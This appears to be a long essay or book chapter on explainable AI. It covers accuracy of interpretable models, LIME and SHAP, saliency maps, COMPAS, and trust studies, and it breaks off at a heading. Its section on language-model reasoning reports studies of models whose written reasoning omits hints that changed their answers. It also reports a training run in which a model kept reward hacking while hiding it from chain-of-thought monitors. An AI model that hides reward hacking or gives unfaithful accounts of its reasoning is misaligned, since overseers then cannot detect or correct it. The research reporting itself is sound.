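For forecasting what people will do from a short table of facts, such as whether they will repay a loan or commit another crime, a good readable model is usually at most a few points less accurate than a black-box model, and often there is no measurable difference. This holds for additive models and carefully optimized trees, but less reliably for linear models. Foundation models have probably widened the gap a little, and they may widen it further.

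Using a readable model is riskier when the data is a table of measurements that nearly determine the answer, such as sensor readings of a gesture. A small model can lose 10 or 20 percentage points of accuracy on such data, and a linear model can lose far more. For photographs and free text, simple models aren't accurate enough to be a realistic option, so the practical choice is between a black box and a network that people can read only in part.

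These are averages, but a hospital can measure the loss of accuracy on its own data. Rudin and colleagues recommend training black boxes first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods. Semenova and colleagues suggested in 2019 that if several very different methods do about equally well in that first step without overfitting, the Rashomon set (the set of models with close to the best accuracy) may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

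Measuring a small difference in accuracy takes many cases, though. If a model is right about 80% of the time, chance alone shifts its measured accuracy on 1,000 patients by more than a point in either direction. A small hospital may never find out whether its readable model gets one more diagnosis in 100 wrong than a black-box model would.

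## Do explanations match what the model did?

A hospital that can't measure how much accuracy it would lose by switching to a readable model might keep its black box and add a program that explains the predictions. Accuracy stays the same, because explaining a prediction doesn't change it. The hospital can add explanations to software it has already bought, including image models that have no simple substitute. Doctors can also compare the explanations with what they know.

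In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a black-box classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified about 94% of the test messages correctly. But their explanation program showed that, for one message, the classifier had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A reader who knows no mathematics can see from this that the classifier would do badly on messages from anywhere else.

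All of this depends on the explanation being faithful. If the classifier had relied on words other than those in the explanation, the researchers would have fixed the wrong problem.

### How LIME and SHAP work

The program in that example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It fits a simple model to the black box's behavior around a single case:

1. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a message or graying out patches of a photograph.
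2. It runs the black box on each copy and records the prediction.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a short weighted sum to the recorded predictions. The words or patches that count most in this sum are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the black box's prediction for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's prediction, and π(z) is the copy's weight.

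The explanation can depend on how quickly the weights fall off, which somebody has to choose. Suppose a black box predicts the same risk of death for everyone aged 70 to 85, and a much higher risk from 86. For an 80-year-old patient, copies aged 78 to 82 would make age look irrelevant, while copies aged 70 to 90 would make it look important. Each explanation is correct for its own range, but a doctor who sees only one could easily misread it.

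Sometimes no simple model of this kind will work. If a black box labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, LIME can't explain this by highlighting patches, since every patch is sepia. A weighted sum also fits badly if the predictions vary sharply even among close copies of the input. LIME can measure how well the sum fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that measurement.

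SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) instead measures how far each fact moved a prediction away from the average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the method from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among the players. Suppose a model uses only two facts about pneumonia patients. Its average predicted risk of death is 10%, and it predicts 36% for a patient who is 80 and has lung disease. SHAP divides the extra 26 percentage points between the two facts. The average prediction would be 20% given only the patient's age and 14% given only the lung disease. The points assigned to each fact depend on which one is added first, so SHAP calculates them in both orders and takes the average.

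| Order | Points for age | Points for lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 36 − 20 = 16 |
| Lung disease first | 36 − 14 = 22 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 16 | 10 |

For a model with n facts, the share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

Here S runs through every set of facts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of facts in it, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those facts are known. With 46 facts, as in the pneumonia data, there are about 35 trillion such sets for each fact, so programs estimate the shares from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of adding up contributions that satisfies three conditions, one of which is that the shares add up exactly to the prediction.

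Readers can still misunderstand an explanation whose total is exact. A doctor who read that age added 16 points might expect the model to give an 80-year-old without lung disease a risk of 10 + 16 = 26%. The model would give less than 20%, because 20% is its average for 80-year-olds with and without the disease. The 16 points are age's fair share under one definition of fairness, and the model never calculated them.

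### Must every explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, users who can't tell which 10% is wrong can't trust the explanation or the model.

This argument applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "The model would have approved this loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less," can be exactly true even though it couldn't replace the model, and anyone able to run the model can check it. It can still mislead, because somebody has to choose it from many equally true statements. Sullivan (2024) makes this point in *SIDEs* about explanations that describe what would have changed a decision.

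LIME and SHAP go further than this, because they rank all the facts by importance. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that LIME calculates differently from the black box and sometimes reaches a different result, but argues that it can still be useful. Physicists explain the behavior of gases with the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they never interacted. Their interactions make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature, and the law helps students see this. Fleisher thinks LIME's inaccuracies are useful in a similar way. Giving a minor factor a weight of zero shows the reader that it can be ignored. Looking only at similar cases directs a loan applicant toward small changes, such as earning slightly more, which are more practical than large ones.

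Fleisher is right that an inexact explanation can still teach people something, as the ideal gas law does. But physicists know where that law fails, and use another equation at high pressure, while a doctor looking at a LIME chart usually has no warning that the chart may be wrong. In tests that Sullivan cites, the best explanation method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. The doctor can't tell from an average like that whether to believe the explanation for a particular patient.

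Sullivan compares the gas law with a less successful simplification. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modeled nitrogen pollution from roads as if it spread only five kilometers, while letting pollution from farms spread much farther. This saved computing time but put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped the simplification. So a simplification can be harmless for one purpose and damaging for another. For example, if LIME gives a minor factor a weight of zero, that may not matter to a doctor who wants the main reason for a prediction, but it matters a great deal to an auditor checking whether the model uses that factor at all.

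In one test Sullivan proposes, the tester removes every fact that the explanation treats as irrelevant and runs the black box again. If the decision changes, the explanation was wrong about that case. A hospital could do this for each patient so that doctors know when to disregard an explanation, but it would have to decide what to put in place of the missing facts. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP don't yet meet the standard that the gas law does.

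Fleisher admits that LIME and SHAP may disagree about which fact mattered most to the same prediction, though this doesn't prove that either is wrong. For the 80-year-old in the LIME example, a version of LIME that used only patients of nearly the same age would give age no weight, while SHAP, which compares the patient with the average, might give it a lot of weight. But a patient who hears only that age was "the most important factor" can't tell which comparison this was based on. People can also manipulate such explanations to hide what a model relies on.

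### Race and the COMPAS score

Rudin's main example of a misleading explanation comes from ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS. As Rudin describes it, ProPublica approximated the secret COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

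A linear approximation could give race a role that it doesn't have in the real formula. Suppose the COMPAS formula doesn't use race, and adds many points for defendants in their late teens, fewer for those in their twenties, and hardly any after that. A straight line can't follow this curve, so it gives the youngest defendants scores that are too low. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average, so adding race to the approximation would make up part of the shortfall and match the COMPAS scores more closely.

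Rudin's criticism applies only to the claim about what is in the formula. It doesn't affect the finding that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, because that finding came from counting COMPAS's incorrect predictions. Rudin also hasn't shown that race is absent from the formula, which would be much easier to settle if the company published it.

SHAP can run into the same problem. Suppose a model uses only one fact, predicting a 60% chance of re-arrest for people with prior offenses and 20% for people without. Half of all defendants have priors, so the average prediction is 40%. In one group, three-quarters have priors, so the group's average is 50%. Now take a member of that group who has priors:

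- If SHAP counts the group first, the group earns 10 points and the priors earn 10.
- If it counts the priors first, they earn all 20 points and the group earns none.

On average, group membership gets 5 of the 20 points, although the model never used it. This follows from Lundberg and Lee's starting definition, in which v(S) is the expected prediction given the known facts.

In practice, programs often treat the facts as independent and fill in the unknown ones from randomly chosen people. The group then correctly gets no credit. But the program may run the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with a 60-year-old's criminal record. The model's predictions for them then affect the explanation given to a real person.

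Rudin prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends". These terms are more accurate, and they also reflect what the results are good for. It is useful to know that one group gets higher scores, even when group membership isn't the reason for anyone's score.

### What heatmaps show

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that most affected the prediction. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute", and they look almost the same. A map can show which regions a network used without showing how it used them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label can look much the same.

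Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a more basic test in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and redrew the maps. A map that described the network's reasoning should have changed completely. Maps from some popular methods hardly changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the photograph. Maps from other methods, including one of the simplest, did change.

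This test can expose a bad method, but passing it is weak evidence that a method is good. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that maps containing no useful information can get high scores on it.

In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays and found that all of them located disease less accurately than radiologists did. The maps may misrepresent which parts of the image the network used, or they may correctly show that it used the wrong parts. In the second case a map would be a valuable warning about the network, but a doctor can't tell from the map alone which case applies.

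### Reasoning that language models write

Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT don't need a second program to explain their answers, because they can write out reasoning themselves. Many now write pages of it before they answer. The way these models work doesn't guarantee that this reasoning shows how they reached the answer. A model produces one word or piece of a word at a time, and each takes a calculation with billions of numbers that never appear in the text. The written words feed into the next calculation, so they can affect the answer, much as written notes help a person do long division. But the model may already have been heading for a particular answer before it wrote anything. It has learned from human writing what a good argument looks like, so it can produce one for an answer that it reached in some other way.

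Several recent experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning does not always determine its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which models had settled on an answer before generating any reasoning. In another experiment, researchers corrupted individual reasoning steps and found that those after about the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning had no influence on the answer.

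Researchers mostly measure faithfulness by planting hints in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)", or suggested a wrong answer in the question itself. Such hints cut accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the hint.

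In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers repeated the exercise with newer models trained to reason at length. They counted how often the written reasoning mentioned the hint when the hint had changed the model's answer. In many tests, it did so less than 20% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, as *Lie to Me* (2026) notes, so the length of an explanation is no reason to believe it.

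*Lie to Me* extends these measurements to 12 models that anyone can download. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and how a model was trained predicted its score better than its size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes another experiment, in which a common kind of training that rewards a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. The result also depends on how researchers plant the hint, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026). These percentages therefore describe particular tests and don't measure how much of a model's everyday reasoning is faithful.

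*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that what a model acknowledges in its reasoning can differ from what it acknowledges in its final answer. Many users read only the answer, so what they see may be even less faithful than the reasoning.

### Google's accident

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) explain why Google doesn't train its models to stop writing reasoning that developers dislike. Their example is a small training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good grade in training without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

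The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Over the course of the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone monitoring those words would have thought the problem was going away. In fact, signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of hacks, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run wasn't part of any product, but such accidents aren't unique to Google. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*,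 describes several at Anthropic. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a common name for written reasoning.)

The same figures also show how informative written reasoning can be when nobody has trained against it. At the start of Google's run, the reasoning mentioned about 89% of the hacks. OpenAI found something similar in 2025, in an experiment described in *CoT Monitoring*. An older model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini, to catch it hacking programming tasks. This could work far better than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs. When OpenAI made the monitor's verdict part of the training, a little of this pressure improved behavior, but too much produced models that kept hacking and stopped writing about it.

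Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that simple hints make written reasoning look less reliable than it is. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down. If decoding the hint takes a long calculation, the model needs to write out the steps, and METR found that its reasoning then nearly always showed it using the hint. This suggests that written reasoning is most informative about tasks too difficult for a model to do without written steps. It is much less informative about influences that don't require such steps, such as a user's stated opinion or an applicant's name.

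A model's statement that it intends to cheat is usually credible. The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence that the model doesn't intend to cheat, especially if the developer has penalized models for writing such things.

### "Results with supporting reasoning"

People often say they would rely more on a system that gives supporting reasoning with its results. That reasoning might show that the answer is right, or it might show how the system reached it, and only the second requires a faithful explanation. A mathematician can check a language model's proof line by line, and the proof is just as valid if the model guessed the answer first. Similarly, a radiologist who reads that a tumor looks malignant because its edge is ragged can look at the edge. Such reasoning helps only if people check it.

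Faithfulness matters when someone uses an explanation to draw conclusions about other cases. Suppose a model calls a tumor malignant because of a label printed on the scan, but the explanation cites the tumor's ragged edge. If the edge really is ragged, the stated reason is still a good one for this patient. But it would give the hospital false confidence about the next scan, which might have a different label. Faithfulness also matters to auditors looking for discrimination and to borrowers with a legal right to know the actual reasons they were refused a loan.

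The three rules from Broward County are both the explanation and the calculation, but with a black-box model someone has to test whether the two match. If the explanation for a rejected loan application is the applicant's debt, the lender can lower the debt figure, keep the other inputs the same and run the model again. If the application is still rejected however low the figure goes, the explanation was at best incomplete.

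## Do people prefer and trust explained predictions?

Most people who read an explanation will judge it by whether it sounds right rather than testing it. Advocates of interpretable models often say that doctors and the public won't accept a system that gives no reasons. Researchers have asked people whether this is true and observed whether explanations make people more willing to follow a model's advice.

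### What people say they want

Doctors wanted explanations from computers long before deep learning. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that advise on diagnosis and treatment. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on such a program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its advice ranked highest, averaging 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

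The ratings don't quite support that conclusion. A physician who doesn't insist on perfection may still care a great deal about accuracy, and nobody asked the physicians how many extra wrong diagnoses they would accept in return for explanations. The sample was also unusual. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors, only 41% of those who were mailed the questionnaire.

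*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 members of the public in the United States and Britain. In one, 170 Americans read about uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5 overall, 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing pictures. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons answered a similar question about "understandable" AI, and their average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. Another 261 Americans rated the importance of explanations for models that were between 60% and 90% accurate. Their ratings were slightly lower for the more accurate models, but the average was at least 3.72 at every level of accuracy.

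In two further studies, participants had to choose between accuracy and explainability. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. Zero meant indifference and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 Americans recruited online and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344. People leaned further toward accuracy when the stakes were high or when the AI was handing out something in short supply, such as vaccines, although this effect was tiny in the larger sample. A separate group of 84 participants had said that explanations mattered most under those same conditions.

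Both averages are only about a quarter of a standard deviation from zero, so many people probably preferred the explainable AI. The choice was also extreme. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless even if it can be explained well, and a hospital is more likely to choose between a points score and a black box that is a point or two better. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned "mistakes", may have made people value accuracy more. Their results are good evidence that the public likes explanations, and fairly good evidence that people would not generally refuse an accurate system without them.

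### How much explanations raise trust

The broadest evidence on trust comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), which combined 90 studies of how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The pooled correlation was 0.196, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Atf and Lewis call this "moderate" in their summary, but later in the paper they class correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. Explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared).

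The studies' results also varied by more than chance would explain. Based on the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in any one setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. So a hospital can't assume that explanations will raise its doctors' trust by the average amount.

Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. A correlation between people's ratings of explanations and their reported trust doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust. People who already trust a program may think better of its explanations. They may also rate both highly because the product is polished, or because they tend to agree with every statement on a form. The correlation also doesn't show whether the systems deserved the trust they got.

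*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 800 people recruited on one website and 711 on another. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Each person made predictions alone, then saw an AI's predictions for the same couples and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart, made with SHAP or LIME, of the facts that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Half of the participants, chosen independently of who saw a chart, learned after each revised prediction what the couple had actually done.

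Ahn and colleagues didn't rely on people's word for how much they trusted the AI. They calculated the weight each person gave its advice:

weight of advice = (final prediction − initial prediction) / (AI's prediction − initial prediction).

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's prediction of 80% and revises their estimate to 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the AI and 1 if they adopt its prediction.

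Learning the outcomes raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both groups. The estimates for the charts ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four was statistically significant. Ahn and colleagues conclude that interpretability had no robust effect on trust. But all four estimates were positive, and the charts raised trust a little when the researchers combined the two groups, so a small effect is still possible. It would be smaller than the meta-analysis would suggest. Its correlation of 0.196 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, roughly three times the charts' effect. Perhaps people report more trust than they act on, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

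The participants had no special knowledge of the couples and little at stake beyond their pay, so doctors might respond differently. Showing people the outcomes is also often impossible. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk of developing a disease may wait years to learn whether the estimate was accurate, whereas an explanation is available immediately.

The evidence on doctors is limited. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practicing clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two, depending on the explanation. Clear, brief explanations tended to increase trust, while complicated or contradictory ones could reduce it.

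A simple count of studies gives one with two physicians the same weight as one with 295. In the larger study, done in Taiwan, physicians said explanations would make them more willing to trust and use an algorithm. In a survey of pathologists, about 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. But in a study of 223 physicians, marking X-rays to show what the advice was based on had little or no effect on trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies.

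### Empty explanations

Some of the trust may come from being given a reason, whatever the reason is. The best-known evidence is an experiment at a library's copying machine, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). A researcher asked people about to use the machine to let someone else go first. Some heard no reason, some heard that the researcher was in a rush, and others heard "because I have to make copies", which added no information because everyone uses a copying machine to make copies.

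*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) gives the results for a small request, to copy five pages. Without a reason, 60% of people agreed, compared with 94% who heard the real reason and 93% who heard the empty one. Waiting for five pages is a minor inconvenience, so these figures don't show that an empty reason would work when more is at stake. People also don't ignore the content of reasons altogether. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication with 82 people, reports that compliance depended on the kind of reason they heard.

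Eiband and colleagues then tested empty explanations in software. They asked 30 Germans with a background in information technology to use a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got real ones, for example that the app used age, weight and height to work out how many calories the mother needed. Ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

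| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations worked nearly as well as the real ones. Slightly more people felt they had understood the algorithm after reading the empty explanations, which contained no information about it. The real explanations did better on trust, with six people strongly agreeing that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the other group. With ten people in each group, none of these results is firm. If explanations had no effect on the choice of lunch, a split as uneven as four to none would still occur about 9% of the time.

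Other experiments suggest that an explanation has to look reasonable to increase trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people who saw weak explanations, which made little sense to a human, underestimated an image classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that people given plausible explanations were less likely to follow an AI than people given none. Participants judged whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and the explanations didn't reflect how the AI worked. People with opinions about pop songs may find it easy to argue with a stated reason.

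People can therefore lose trust in a good model because its explanations look odd, and could presumably come to trust a bad one because its explanations look sensible. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

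### When trust is warranted

The diet app's recommendations were the same in all three groups, and so were the AI's predictions in the dating experiment. Any extra trust the explanations produced came without better advice, so greater trust in a model doesn't imply that it is more dependable.

An explanation might still have given people a good reason to trust advice that was sound all along. In 2021 the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed a way to test whether trust in a model is warranted, meaning that the model's trustworthiness causes it. A researcher can make the model worse and see whether people trust it less. If a hospital's doctors were just as confident in a deliberately damaged model that came with equally fluent explanations, their trust in the original would be unwarranted, even if the original was excellent.

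People's trust in a model responds more to its performance when they are shown outcomes than when they are shown charts. In the dating experiment, participants who had followed the AI and ended up further from the truth gave less weight to its advice on the next couple, but only if they had learned the outcome. They may well have overreacted, because one bad prediction is weak evidence against a model that was more accurate than they were on average.

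*The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarizes an account of trust by the philosophers Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi. They hold that to trust a system fully is to believe it is trustworthy and therefore rely on it without monitoring it. A doctor who checks every diagnosis a model makes is using the model but doesn't trust it in this sense. Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations could in principle justify such trust, but they argue that current explanation methods don't entitle physicians to monitor medical AI any less, except perhaps in a few simple uses.

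Greater trust in readable models can undermine another argument for them, that people can catch their errors, because people who trust a model may check it less often. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 50 of every 1,000 patients, and doctors catch every mistake in the cases they check. If they check half the cases at random, about 25 mistakes get through. If good explanations lead them to check only one case in ten, about 45 do. The doctors save a lot of time, which may benefit other patients, but the hospital's diagnoses become less dependable even though the model hasn't changed.

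Asking people how much they trust a system also reveals little about when they follow it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. The weight of advice improves on a questionnaire because it records what people do, but it doesn't distinguish following good advice from following bad advice.

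### Can preferences be evidence?

People's preferences still matter in practice, because a model that doctors ignore doesn't help any patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability in medicine partly on the ground that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. For example, suppose that doctors working alone diagnose 80% of patients correctly, a black box 90% and a readable model 87%. The doctors are willing to use the black box for 400 of 1,000 patients and the readable model for 800, and they accept its answer whenever they use it. The number of correct diagnoses is then

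with the black box, 400 × 0.90 + 600 × 0.80 = 840;

with the readable model, 800 × 0.87 + 200 × 0.80 = 856.

The less accurate model does more good because the doctors use it twice as often.

People often neglect useful algorithms. Ahn and colleagues cite a review of 136 comparisons between algorithms and human experts in making health predictions. The algorithms did better in 64 and about equally well in another 64, yet health workers rarely used them. Nussberger and colleagues mention an experiment in which people avoided a joke-recommending AI because they found it opaque, although they knew it was more accurate than humans. But opacity can't be the whole explanation, since many of the algorithms that doctors have neglected were simple formulas. A hospital might also get its doctors to use a black-box model by showing them how often it has been right. Their reluctance is a good reason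 to prefer an interpretable model only if that doesn't work.

A bolder claim is that people's preference for explained predictions is itself evidence that those predictions are more dependable. Experienced users may have noticed that explanations saved them from mistakes, even if they never kept count. This is most plausible for people who later learn which predictions were wrong, such as radiologists who see the biopsy results. It is much less plausible for judges, who don't learn what a prisoner would have done if released.

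The surveys give this defense little support. Most of the people in Nussberger's studies were judging imaginary systems. In 1981 research groups were still developing the programs that Teach and Shortliffe asked about, so few of the physicians can have had experience with them. Physicians with extensive computing experience also made much the same demands as those with none, which suggests that the wish for explanations didn't come from seeing them work.

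One study in the review of clinicians did involve experienced users, 41 physicians and pharmacists who often worked with decision-support systems. They found some kinds of explanation easier to understand than others and complained that long ones took too much effort. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them recognize wrong ones.

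## Do explanations help people catch wrong predictions?

People can like an explanation and still miss the mistake it might have revealed, so researchers also test how people use explanations. They give everyone the same cases and the same advice from a model, but show explanations only to a randomly chosen group. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can count how often each group follows correct advice and how often it rejects wrong advice.

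### When more agreement helps

Overall accuracy mixes these two counts. If a question has only two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

a × f + (1 − a) × r,

where a is the share of cases the model gets right, f is the share of right advice the person follows, and r is the share of wrong advice the person rejects.

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and doctors follow 70% of its right advice and reject 40% of its wrong advice. They decide correctly in 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 62.5% of cases. The hospital then adds explanations that make the doctors 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the model, whether or not it is right. They now follow 80% of the right advice and reject only 30% of the wrong advice, and their accuracy rises to 67.5%. The hospital would probably call this a success, although its doctors are catching fewer of the model's mistakes. At another hospital,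 where unfamiliar equipment reduced the model's accuracy to 40%, the same change would lower the doctors' accuracy from 52% to 50%.

Suppose a model's accuracy on a two-choice task is a, and explanations raise the rate at which people agree with it by d, whether it is right or wrong. People's accuracy then changes by (2a − 1) × d, which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. An experiment that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones or just made them agree more often.

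### Used cars and a language model

A recent experiment with a language model had results much like those in this example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw photographs and specifications of 16 cars, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts.

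Some participants also saw a short explanation written by the model. Others saw two more verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. A final group saw the extra verdicts and an explanation of each verdict.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
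| Advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Overall, people who saw explanations followed 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% for people who didn't. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% for those without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the explanations led to slightly more correct decisions, but there is no sign that they helped people spot mistakes.

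Showing people separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications made them worse at spotting mistakes, reducing the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants treated agreement between the two as confirmation, although the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Seeing the two disagree did not change participants' decisions. If these rates held for other models, showing the separate verdicts would lower people's accuracy with any model that was right less than about 55% of the time.

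All four groups would have done better by accepting all the advice, which was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 21% of their decisions and wrong advice in only 10%.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

GPT-5.1 is a black box, and its written explanations may not have reflected how it made its predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested an interpretable model instead, in four experiments with 3,800 people.

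Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. One version of the model used two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, and the other used eight. Half of the participants who had a model could see its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while the rest saw only its predictions. The two versions predicted the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

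People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were much better than the others at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because its estimates were better than theirs.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median.

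The researchers suspected that the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual. Among them, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared, but there was no clear advantage either, even though the weights showed exactly why the model's price was too high.

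Too much detail also made the model harder to understand. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than every other group, including people who saw no weights.

The experiments are limited as evidence about doctors or engineers. The participants were members of the public, and a real estate agent would probably have noticed the apartment's three bathrooms. In the first three experiments, participants also received a flat fee regardless of how accurate their estimates were. The researchers made up the apartment, so it had no actual sale price, and their view that the model overpriced it rests on common sense and on the lower estimates of people who had no model. But the results count against the idea that people will catch a model's mistakes just because they can see how it works.

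### When people are as good as the model

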